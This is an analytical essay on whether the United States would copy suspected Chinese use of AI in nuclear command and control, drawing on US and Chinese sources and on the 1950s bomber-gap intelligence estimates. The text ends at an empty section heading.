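# Would the United States Match Suspected Chinese Use of AI in Nuclear Command?

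## AI in nuclear command and the argument for matching China

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn a government of attack, inform its leader's decision and carry orders to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 comprises some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising it to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. China's government publishes far less about its own NC3 system. Both countries are putting artificial intelligence into their armed forces. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not settle how far AI might be used in the systems that support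 it.

One worry is that if American officials suspect China has put AI into its nuclear command, and cannot check, they may come under pressure to do the same, even if the suspicion is wrong. The usual precedents are the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans feared Soviet leads that did not exist. How well these precedents fit depends a good deal on what matching China would mean, that is, on where in the command system the AI is used.

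### From a sensor to a missile crew

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) describes what would happen if a country fired ballistic missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would process the data and send it to North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Nebraska (which is responsible for the nuclear forces), and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams would then give their commanders an initial level of confidence that the attack is real. If confidence is high, and especially if a crisis is already under way, the president could hear of the attack within minutes of the launch.

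Radar confirmation takes longer. Five sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect an intercontinental missile in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. The Americans want both radar and infrared sensors, an approach called "dual phenomenology", because the two rely on different physics and whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other. But *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) puts the total warning of an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and a president could order a launch before any radar data arrives.

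Meanwhile, officials hold an emergency conference over secure lines, usually adding more senior people until someone brings in the president. If they start to discuss striking back, the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre opens a formal decision conference. The president's military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can pick one of these, ask for a new one, or wait for the missiles to land. Planners can draw up a small new strike fairly quickly, though not one with hundreds of weapons. The president can order a strike without anyone else's agreement, by reading out an identifying code from a card called the "biscuit".

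The command centre can turn that order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and send it within a minute. Missile crews open a safe, compare the codes inside with those in the message and enter the strike plan's number into their launch computers. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-officer crews, whose launch commands count as votes. Submarines would need about 15 minutes after receiving the order to be ready to fire.

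Designers of this system have to satisfy two conflicting demands, which Hays describes as the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Some of the slowness is therefore deliberate. Electronic locks on the warheads, for instance, add a step that gives humans one more chance to catch a mistake. A tool whose main attraction is speed is an awkward fit for a process with intentional delays.

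### Where AI could enter

Some uses of AI support this path without being part of it. Software can predict which component will fail, defend networks against intruders, or route a message around jamming. Contributors to War on the Rocks wrote in 2026 that Pentagon work on AI extends to the cybersecurity of NC3, while most of it goes into planning, intelligence analysis and office work. An error in a support use can still be serious, since an order that never arrives violates the "always" half of the rule, but the software does not issue attack warnings or recommend responses.

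Warning and decision-support uses fall in the first half of the path, between the satellite and the president. AI would merge data from different sensors, distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, summarise intelligence for the emergency conference, and draft or rank options. Hays notes that the Missile Defense Agency has already experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, suggested in ChinaTalk's 2026 discussion *Nukes and AI* that software might show a president during a war which targets other strikes had already destroyed.

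The main argument for such tools is that faster and clearer warning would leave people more of the half-hour to think. The argument against them is that the president would still decide, but using a picture of events that a machine had assembled. People under stress tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement, a habit researchers call automation bias. There have also been very few nuclear crises from which a model could learn, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. They recall the false alarm of 1983, when a partly automated Soviet warning system reported American missiles that were not there.

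Launch automation can order or release a nuclear strike without a fresh human decision. The standard example is the Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to The Washington Times (2024), it can launch intercontinental missiles using commands prepared in advance if sensors detect a nuclear strike after the commanders are dead or incapacitated. Russia probably still runs Perimeter, which does not require modern AI.

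The boundaries between these uses are less clear than the labels suggest. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit their own targets. A human made the first decision, but whether any later step counts as a new decision is a matter of definition. The United States has no nuclear delivery systems that work this way. AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems can also shape what nuclear decision-makers believe without their knowing it, observes Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he calls direct integration unproven but indirect integration "all but certain".

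Governments describe their safeguards as keeping a "human in the loop", which means that a person must take part before an action is carried out. They differ on which actions this covers, so the phrase alone does not establish where AI may be used. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review applied it to actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, while the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who pressed for the American commitment, told ChinaTalk that people who shorten it to "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) are "profoundly wrong". He wants AI used throughout warning and detection, with a human deciding whether to launch.

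### How one side's system becomes the other side's problem

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Much of deterrence depends on this, because an attacker gains little from striking first if the victim can still retaliate. Surviving missiles are useless if no order reaches them, so a second-strike capability depends on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) as much as on missile submarines.

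A government that doubts its forces or leaders would survive an attack may turn to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Terminology varies. The Pentagon and State Department tend to say "launch under attack" for a launch that relies on several independent sensors. Su and colleagues consider this misleading because the missiles would still leave before any warhead had exploded. Hays uses "launch under attack" only for waiting until the first detonations. American officials are deliberately unclear about which course they would take. Firing before impact makes a false alarm far more dangerous and raises the value of anything that might provide faster or more reliable warning.

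The two sides face a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make the other less safe, and the other responds. It can match its rival by building the same kind of system, or counter with something different, such as hardened communications or forces that are harder to find. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. Its author feared that AI and better sensors would expose American missile submarines, and recommended missiles on road-mobile launchers. That would be a response to a rival's AI, possibly a very expensive one, that involves no American AI.

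### Five claims in a row

The hypothesis about China packs together several claims that people tend to make in one breath:

1. The United States cannot see what China has done with AI in its nuclear command.
2. Analysts or officials fill the blank with a high estimate.
3. The estimate becomes a political demand to respond.
4. The government meets the demand by copying.
5. China sees this and reacts.

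Of the hypothesis's claims, the one with the most public support is that Americans cannot see whether China uses AI in its NC3. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds that Chinese documents on nuclear forces have tended to offer principles rather than operational detail, and that most information about the structure of China's NC3 comes from secondary sources. A software update in a command bunker is also easier to hide than a new missile silo, which shows up in satellite photographs. Su and colleagues note that in China NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for command systems, whereas the American definition includes a broader set of infrastructure, so "China has AI in its NC3" could mean different things to its writer and its translator. The hypothesis also requires that secret intelligence cannot detect China's use of AI,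 which public sources cannot show.

A high estimate requires analysts to resolve their doubts upwards, as Americans did in the 1950s. They assumed that the Soviet Union would build the bomber fleet they would have built themselves, and in 1955 they forecast nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, a figure recounted in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). The same habit would not obviously inflate an estimate of Chinese AI. An American who projected American practice onto Beijing would expect decision-support tools with a human in charge, which is a fairly mild guess. There is also no number to inflate, so the error would be about what a system does, such as mistaking a program that sorts radar data for an automated launch system.

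A similar leap appeared in The Washington Times in August 2024. The paper reported that China's refusal to accept limits on AI in nuclear weapons was raising concern that Beijing might be considering an automated response system. The refusal was weak evidence of that. Chinese officials said that even discussing such systems with the Americans would undermine deterrence, and three months later Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same article, US officials said only that it was unclear how China's rocket force would use AI in a crisis, which is far short of a high estimate.

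An estimate can become a demand to match China only if it leaves classified channels and reaches people who gain from repeating it. They could draw on language already in use. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists present-day fears of a "hypersonic missile gap" and a "microelectronics gap" with China. But the demand would have to concern nuclear command in particular. General calls to win an AI race are common and need not mention NC3. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan makes such a call without mentioning NC3 at all.

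The argument seems weakest when applied to copying. It works only if the rival's kind of system would be worth having for the United States, and worth more than the available counters. It also requires that suspicion of China caused the American decision, which is hard to establish. Yuan (2026) argues that militaries with more advanced AI have clear advantages, increasingly in the nuclear domain too. If American planners believe this, they have reason to adopt AI whatever China does, so an observer who sees both countries buying similar tools cannot infer that one copied the other. The test is whether suspicion led the United States to do something it would not otherwise have done, or to act sooner or with less checking.

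China's reaction, finally, depends on what Beijing can observe and what it finds threatening. China can observe the United States more easily than the reverse, since Saalman ranks the United States as by far the most forthcoming of the three countries in her survey. But Beijing may feel threatened by something other than AI in American nuclear command. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that China and Russia worried that better technology for tracking mobile missile launchers would endanger their ability to retaliate. AI that hunts for launchers could therefore provoke China even if the United States left its own nuclear command unchanged, and a Chinese build-up in response would not be evidence for the chain.

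An argument that chains five claims together is weaker than it seems. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a one in three chance of being true. The 80% is illustrative, and the claims are not strictly necessary, since a senator could demand a response because of a rumour, without an estimate to support it. But even excellent evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next.

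### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Published versions of the argument are more cautious than the full chain of reasoning. The closest to a general statement comes from Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who wrote in October 2025 that "fear of being left behind may push a state" towards more automation and AI in its nuclear forces. This claim is tentative and applies to states in general. Their example for the United States is its withdrawal in 2025 of new restrictions on AI, a Commerce Department rule on exports of advanced chips and models. They connect the withdrawal to competition with China but add that it did not necessarily affect US nuclear forces. The example shows that rivalry with China can change American AI policy, but it is weak evidence about nuclear command.

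Their South Asian example is more instructive. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the conflict of May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a significant incentive for Pakistan to speed up its nuclear response with AI. The time pressure comes from the missile's speed and the short distance, and it would exist even if India had no AI in its nuclear command. Adopting AI for this reason would be closer to countering India than to copying it.

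Also in October 2025, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani wrote for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, that both governments are opaque about AI in NC3. They ask whether the silence reflects inattention or a deliberate choice to keep an advantage. They think it is unrealistic to expect the two governments to agree on limits, and they blame competition for a gap in oversight. Their argument supports the first claim in the chain and provides a motive for some of the rest, but they do not predict that the United States will copy China.

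Shanahan comes nearest to the historical analogy. He has warned of a repeat of the "bomber-missile gap" error, in which a state arms against a lead its rival does not have. In his 2025 article, he writes that the "mere perception" that a state is integrating AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising, but he reports no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intends to put AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures.

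A year later, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) took a harder tone, describing the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing to integrate AI tools" into both conventional forces and nuclear command. Events may explain some of the difference between Kimball and Shanahan, and definitions surely explain some of it, since "AI tools" in nuclear command could include anything from a maintenance program to a launch computer.

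### What matching would amount to

If the United States suspected China of using AI for support tasks, matching it would mean buying software that predicts breakdowns or detects intruders. The United States has good reason to want such software whatever China does. If the suspicion were wrong, acting on it would do little harm beyond the money spent and perhaps some new vulnerabilities from hurried installation.

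With warning and decision support, the stakes are higher and the motives harder to separate. American officials already want these tools, so suspicion of China would probably affect how quickly they are adopted and how rigorously they are tested more than whether they are adopted. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) offers useful questions for judging how dangerous a step would be, including what role humans keep and how far the AI becomes a single point of failure. A program that checks a human analyst's reading of satellite data does well on both counts. The same program does badly if the analysts are gone and it also processes the radar data, because one piece of software then interprets both independent sensors and can be wrong about both.

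McGuire's objection is strongest against matching a suspected launch-automation system. In his account, Russia automated retaliation because its leaders did not trust their own people to carry out the order, not to close a "dead hand gap". American commanders have high confidence that their people would carry it out, so he argues that automating the American chain of command would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. This is one former official's judgement, and it might change under a different president or if the command system became more vulnerable. If he is right, even a confirmed Chinese dead hand would give American planners no reason to build one, though it would give them a strong reason to drop any plan that depended on killing China's leaders first.

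## What is known about AI in China's nuclear command

Nobody has published evidence that an AI system is working inside China's nuclear command. Chinese officials have said in print that they are improving early warning and command and control, and American officials have described many of the satellites, radars and missiles involved. Outside analysts infer from these statements, and from a large Chinese literature on military AI, that Beijing has good reason to let AI process its warning data and may already be doing so. No public source shows a Chinese system that could launch nuclear weapons without a fresh human decision.

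The evidence varies in quality. Official Chinese statements are the most reliable evidence of what China is building, but they are short and general. US government assessments draw on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and they are hedged with "probably" and "likely". A Chinese technical paper or contract shows that someone is working on a problem, but does not show that nuclear commanders have a working system. The weakest evidence is inference by outsiders, often based on what China could do or would have reason to do.

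Saalman's survey covers the widest range of this material, but its summary is more definite than its body. In the summary, Saalman lists the DF-26 missile, early-warning platforms and the H-6N and H-20 bombers among the systems into which China "has integrated" AI-related functions. In the body, she writes that AI "would" enhance the DF-26's precision-strike capability and that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". An official who read only the summary would come away with a higher estimate of China's AI use than the evidence supports. Much of the survey also concerns missiles, drones and satellites, which are not command systems.

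### Support uses

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys AI for support work. In November 2020 its Strategic Support Force, which then ran space and cyber operations, reportedly hired a company called EverSec to supply an AI platform for cyber threat sensing and early warning. The early warning is of hackers, not missiles, but a researcher searching Chinese contracts for "AI" and "early warning" could easily mistake this contract for one on missile warning. Saalman also cites a 2025 press report that the PLA was using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for non-combat support.

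Chinese nuclear laboratories also use AI for purposes that have little to do with command. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, has published research that uses deep learning to simulate debris from very fast collisions. According to Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads*, the China Institute of Atomic Energy has built a system to help arms-control inspectors tell real warheads from decoys.

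Official Chinese documents contain almost no information about AI in nuclear command. The government's 2017 plan for developing AI mentions nuclear matters only once, in a line about security at nuclear power plants.

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) comes closest to stating outright that China uses AI in nuclear command. Yuan writes that nuclear command and control systems "increasingly rely on expert systems", which are programs that imitate human problem-solving, and on deep learning, for cybersecurity and situational awareness. But the sentence does not name a country, and just before it Yuan writes that public information about the extent of AI integration in China's nuclear forces is hard to find. Quoting the sentence as a finding about China would therefore be a mistake.

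The use of AI for support tasks is well documented for the PLA as a whole. It is a fairly safe inference that nuclear units use it for these tasks too, because they also have networks to defend and equipment to repair.

### Early warning and the move towards launch on warning

The case that China is using AI is stronger in early warning, where it is building a system that could benefit from the technology. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government listed "strategic early warning, command and control" among the nuclear capabilities it was improving, along with missile penetration and rapid response. Arms Control Today, a journal on weapons policy, noted that the government blamed American missile defences and war-fighting capabilities but did not acknowledge its own nuclear build-up or explain the logic behind it.

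The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which it likens to launch on warning. China launched two more satellites, which likely carry infrared sensors, in 2024 and early 2025. Its warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars, which can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, can then corroborate the alert, as in the American network.

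In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a force would have to do to launch before an enemy's warheads arrived. The U.S. Department of Defense believes that China has likely loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles intended for this purpose. War on the Rocks pointed out that much of the data stops in late 2024 or early 2025, so these judgements are becoming dated. In its passage on early warning counterstrike, the department discusses satellites, radars, silos and training but does not mention AI.

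Launch on warning creates a possible role for AI because leaders must quickly confirm an attack from warning data, before the missiles land. A government that plans to retaliate only after absorbing a strike can tolerate some doubt about its sensors, because explosions on its own territory will confirm the attack. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so an alert after four minutes would leave Chinese leaders about 25 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and launch. A missile fired from a submarine closer to China would leave them much less time.

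In those minutes, operators have to discard harmless signals, such as fires and ordinary space launches, and work out whether a satellite detection and a radar track belong to the same object. They also have to estimate where it will land and count how many others are coming. *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 China Brief article, reports that the Chinese experts it surveyed fear this volume of information could overwhelm commanders. The experts suggest that AI could screen the data quickly and separate false warnings from real ones, which would give leaders more time.

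Suppose a satellite network registers 100 harmless heat sources a day and its software mistakes one in 10,000 for an attacking missile, raising a false alarm about every 100 days. If the radar software wrongly confirms one in 10,000 of those false alarms, for unrelated reasons, both systems will be wrong together about once in 2,700 years. Most of that protection disappears if a single AI model interprets both sensors, or if engineers train two models on the same simulated attacks, because the errors are then likely to coincide.

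Launch on warning does not require modern AI, since conventional software has sorted warning data for decades. China's new posture gives it a motive to use AI but is not evidence that it has done so.

Chinese technical work is consistent with the motive. Saalman reports that the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation began work as early as 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars. Researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly developed AI that predicts the course of hypersonic missiles, whose manoeuvres make them harder to track. In 2020, Strategic Support Force units and state institutes ordered satellite systems that merge data from multiple sources.

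All of this would help a nuclear warning centre, but it would also help a commander who wanted to shoot down aircraft or find ships. Some of it has been used that way, as when a Chinese satellite equipped with AI tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in May 2022. Another Chinese satellite, the commercial Jilin-1, reportedly identifies small objects with 95% precision. If so, about one identification in 20 is wrong. That error rate may be tolerable in a search for ships, but it would be far too high for missile warning.

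AI may be most likely to enter Chinese nuclear command through systems that serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. Peter Wood, Alex Stone and Thomas Corbett studied Chinese nuclear command in 2024 for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. According to Saalman, they describe a growing network of satellites and radars that sends data to joint theatre command posts for analysis. Those posts also handle conventional war. If the PLA installs AI there to track ships and aircraft, the same software could start to shape nuclear warning even if no one in Beijing has decided to put AI into nuclear command. Saalman says only that AI "would ostensibly" help the rocket forces sift data and pass on timely analysis.

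China's sensors and its research on AI for warning and decision support are documented, but their combination in a working nuclear system is a plausible inference. The best guess is probably that China is at least testing AI on warning data, with people reading the results.

### What Chinese experts argue

Chinese scholars have disagreed for years about AI in nuclear command. In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng published a report at Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy that contains much of the case on both sides. Saalman summarises their hopeful argument as being that nuclear-armed states that distrust each other struggle to judge each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information. AI might also help inspectors verify disarmament. In 2022 Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University added that AI could make early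 warning more reliable and so reduce the risk of misjudgement. Others imagine AI drafting options for commanders, which would be a bigger step than using it to clean up radar data.

The objections are mostly practical. One Chinese observer cited by China Brief points to the shortage of good training data on nuclear matters. Another objection is poisoning, in which an adversary that works out how a model weighs information shows it some things and hides others until it reaches the wrong conclusion. An adversary could also plant a faked video of a national leader where the other side's intelligence services would find it. Lu Chuanying, who formerly headed a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance, worries that leaders would not understand how an AI-enabled control system had reached its judgement and would start to doubt it in an emergency.

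Cyberattacks make each of these worries worse. Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote in 2021 that AI-enabled attacks could paralyse nuclear systems so fast that a government would feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. They thought the danger was greatest for a country with a launch-on-warning posture, because it would have little time to work out who was responsible. China's own early-warning programme is moving it towards that posture.

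Yuan concludes from this literature that Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI and stress human intervention in nuclear command. They also see no clear sign that nuclear-armed states intend to apply AI to the weapons themselves. They have some confidence that deterrence will hold, because states can protect their forces by hardening, hiding and duplicating them.

Of the arguments in this debate, Chen and Zhu's warning about an arms race bears most directly on whether Washington would match Beijing. They argued that AI can cause trouble just by making a country's second-strike capability less certain, even if retaliation remains possible. If a rival can find mobile missile launchers with AI and attack them with uncrewed weapons at low risk, leaders on the threatened side will feel more pressure to strike first, or they may build more dangerous weapons to make up for the lost deterrence.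 The resulting race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems, and leaders might eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

This resembles the hypothesis about the United States with the two countries swapped, except that the trigger is AI that searches for launchers, not AI in command posts. Chen and Zhu mostly proposed countering such AI with stronger silos, attacks on the enemy's sensors, deception, and software designed to fool the enemy's image recognition. They admitted that even these measures could deepen the security dilemma.

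Later Chinese writers do treat AI in American nuclear command as a threat. China Brief cites a March 2025 article published by the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which links American decisions to put AI into parts of NC3 with a danger to China's ability to retaliate. Even there, the expected Chinese response is more mobile nuclear forces that are better at penetrating defences. Yuan comes closer to a theory of copying, writing that the major nuclear powers pursue AI in NC3 because they assume others are doing the same. Yuan does not tie this general observation to a particular decision in Beijing or Washington.

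Chinese writing on this subject comes mainly from academics and military researchers, and nothing shows that the people who run China's nuclear forces agree with them. China Brief concedes that any analysis of this kind has limited predictive power because Beijing has been opaque about its plans. Chinese papers on military AI also rely heavily on Western writing and give American systems a prominent place, as Saalman shows with examples from institutions that include the PLA's Academy of Military Science. An American analyst may therefore mistake a Chinese summary of American programmes for evidence of China's intentions.

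### Reasons to doubt launch automation

The Party leadership keeps nuclear weapons under tight central control, which is the best reason to doubt that it would let a machine launch them. In Wood, Stone and Corbett's reconstruction, authority over nuclear weapons belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and through which the Party commands the armed forces. In a nuclear campaign, orders would most likely go directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional operations. This saves time and keeps the decision in very few hands. If the leaders will not share this authority with their own theatre commanders, they seem unlikely to give it to software.

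That is an inference from the structure of command, not a published rule. The opposite is also possible, since a leader who distrusts his officers may prefer a machine. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, raises the possibility that AI-enabled command could be a way to overcome disloyalty in the PLA. McGuire explained the Soviet Dead Hand in much the same way.

Xi has reason for distrust. His anti-corruption campaign has removed two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, along with a top engineer and senior figures in the state arms industry. So far, he has responded by replacing people. In 2023 he put navy and air force officers in charge of the Rocket Force, a choice the U.S. Department of Defense interprets as a preference for loyal outsiders. Automation would not solve his problem if the engineers and companies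 he suspects had to build and maintain it.

China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first also counts against automation, though less than it once did. A state that intends to absorb an attack and retaliate later doesn't need a machine that fires within minutes. Launch on warning weakens this argument because it requires speed. But launching on a false alarm would make China the first to use nuclear weapons, so Beijing has a strong reason to have a person check the warning. Xi's 2024 endorsement of human control over nuclear use is also evidence against automation, though it is only a declaration.

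Very little Chinese writing points towards automated launch. Zhang Dongdong's 2022 article mentions better performance from "autonomous nuclear delivery platforms" as a benefit, but this is one academic's list of what AI might do. A delivery platform that steers itself after a human has ordered an attack also differs from a system that gives the order. The case against a Chinese dead hand is circumstantial but considerably stronger than the case for one.

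### Why AI is harder to observe than missiles

Outsiders have a decent idea of how many nuclear weapons China has. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600 warheads, and the U.S. Department of Defense put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. The methods are imperfect. Satellites can photograph a silo more easily than its contents, so American officials write that China has "likely" loaded its silos. Still, the estimates are close to each other, and new evidence can change them.

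People who agree on the number still disagree about what it means. Many people in Washington see a sprint towards parity with the United States, but Zhang (2026), drawing on Chinese sources, argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the size and shape of the force have always followed the leadership's view of who the main adversary is. A debate about China's intentions for AI in nuclear command would start with no agreed number, or even agreement on what to count.

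Satellites cannot detect software, and a warning centre that uses AI may have the same roof, antennas and power lines as one that does not. Extra computers would be a clue, but they could serve many other purposes.

The software can also change overnight, whereas a field of missile silos takes years to build. A programmer can install or remove a model at every command post between one satellite pass and the next. Even if an intelligence agency obtained a perfect description of China's software, it could not be sure that the description was still accurate a month later.

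A program that advises looks the same from outside as one that decides. For example, software might conclude from satellite and radar data, with 97% confidence, that an attack is under way. This is decision support if the result appears on an officer's screen, but launch automation if a few more lines of code send it to the missile crews' launch computers. The radars, cables and machines are identical in both cases. The human role is just as hard to see because it consists of rules and habits. An officer who has the authority to reject the software's advice but has never done so is only formally in the loop.

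Exercises also do not show whether China uses AI in nuclear command. The December 2024 salvo showed that the PLA could launch several missiles quickly, but either well-drilled crews or automated equipment could produce that result.

Yuan also writes that neither side can accurately evaluate the basis of the other's AI decisions or predict what the system may do. Stealing the program would not solve this problem, because even its own engineers may not know how it will respond to a new situation.

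Nouwens suggests that if China develops successful civilian AI for making decisions, outsiders could use it as a proxy for the PLA's likely progress towards AI-enabled command. This is a reasonable measure of what the PLA could build, but it would consistently overstate what the PLA has put into nuclear command. China is very good at civilian AI, so the proxy would keep indicating that a military system was close, whether or not anyone had ordered one.

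The remaining options are to recruit an insider or break into the network, and American intelligence agencies may have done either. Breaking in is dangerous because an intruder who only wants to read the code of a nuclear warning system looks much like one preparing to disable it. An attempt to find out whether China had automated its command could therefore give Beijing a reason to consider automating it. Jiang (2026), in a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, warns that "probing attacks" during a crisis raise the risk of miscalculation, and reports a belief among Chinese strategists that escalation is more likely because cyberattacks are hard to trace.

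American analysts used satellite photographs to lower their estimates of Soviet missiles in 1960 and 1961. They could do this because missile sites are large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else. Satellite photographs would not correct a mistaken estimate of AI in China's nuclear command, so the mistake could last much longer.

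## The bomber gap and how it was estimated

In March 1956 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 75 heavy bombers and forecast that it would have 700 by the middle of 1959. The Soviet air force probably never had as many as 200 of the two types they were counting. The working papers behind the forecast are now public, so readers can trace how analysts projected a fleet of 700 from a few sightings.

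The forecast appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies in which any agency may record its dissent. It covered the Bison, a four-engine jet comparable to the American B-52, and the Bear, a slower propeller-driven bomber with a longer range. Analysts had few sources on either aircraft. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later CIA history, says that Soviet police made spying very hard and that the armed forces showed their new aircraft mainly at parades.

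### Ten aircraft over Moscow

The Bison first appeared in public at the 1954 May Day parade. That year the agencies expected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, which turned out to be a good guess. At an air display in 1955, Soviet crews apparently flew the same ten Bisons around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since an air force can never fly all its aircraft at once, analysts assumed that the Soviets could have up to 40.

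Accounts of the display differ. The CIA history places it on Aviation Day and, a page later, on May Day. According to a 2012 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear weapons, ten Bears and Bisons flew past six times in July, so observers counted 60. In *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* (1957), reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Stuart Symington's Senate subcommittee reported that the Soviets had flown more such bombers in a single May Day formation than the United States had built. That claim is hard to reconcile with a display of ten aircraft, because Time reported in 1955 that Boeing had already built about 30 B-52s.

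Production figures give the circling story some support. The CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) put Bison output at two in 1954 and at most 25 in 1955. If the factory worked at a steady pace, it had built 10 to 15 Bisons by the time of the displays.

Even if observers at the display were tricked into counting ten aircraft as 40, this explains little of the error. The trick would have added 30 aircraft to the count, but the forecast for 1959 was at least 500 too high. The display had a larger effect by persuading analysts that the Soviet Union had begun a crash programme. They then had to guess how fast it would produce bombers.

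### From a factory floor to a forecast

The Soviets built the Bison at Plant No. 23 in Fili, Moscow. CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957) came too late to shape the 1956 forecast, but it shows how analysts studied a factory they could not visit. They measured the roofs in German aerial photographs from September 1942 and got 2.1 million square feet. From returning German prisoners of war and recent ground photographs, they learned which buildings had upper storeys and what the Soviets had added since. The total came to 2.8 million square feet, including a final assembly hall of about 190,000.

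The analysts admitted that they knew nothing of the hall's internal layout and could not work out how aircraft moved through it. Without knowing that, they could infer little about output from its floor space. A hall that held six bombers, for example, would deliver six a month if each spent one month there, but two a month if each spent three. The analysts tentatively linked two new buildings to the Bison because reports of the construction and of the bomber had arrived at about the same time.

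The CIA quarterly estimate based its method for judging how quickly Soviet production would rise on the US aircraft industry's experience since the Second World War, and described new Soviet models as advancing along a "production acceleration curve". Factories do speed up as workers learn the job, so this was a sensible way to estimate how many aircraft a plant could build if its government wanted as many as possible. The method could not be used to tell whether the Soviet government wanted that many.

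CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) contains enough figures to calculate the production rates its forecast required. It projected 700 Bisons by mid-1959, 42 months after January 1956. If the 40 already in units were all that had been built, the Soviets would have had to build (700 − 40) ÷ 42, or about 16 a month.

| | Bison | Bear |
|---|---|---|
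| In operational units, January 1956 | 40 | 35 |
| Total production forecast through mid-1959 | 700 | 460 |
| Implied average output per month | 16 | 10 |
| Share of production expected in units | 57% | 65% |
| In operational units, mid-1959 | 400 | 300 |

The forecast had Fili averaging sixteen bombers a month for three and a half years, which was an extraordinary rate. Boeing had two plants building B-52s. It was then making about six a month, and the Pentagon's goal was a peak of 17, according to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*.

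The starting figures were also too high. By that summer, the CIA's production analysts believed that the Soviets had built no more than 27 Bisons and six Bears by the end of 1955. The March estimate had put 75 bombers in service on January 1, 1956, more than twice the analysts' maximum, though it described the evidence for Bears in operational units as "tenuous".

Late evidence then suggested that Fili had built fewer than ten Bisons in the first half of 1956, for a running total of about 35. Continuing at that rate, eight every six months, would have brought the total to 83 by mid-1959, and the Soviet Union built fewer than 100. The two figures are close partly by luck, since output went up and down, but extending the observed rate would still have been more accurate than the acceleration curve by hundreds of aircraft.

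### The Air Force, the CIA and Senator Symington

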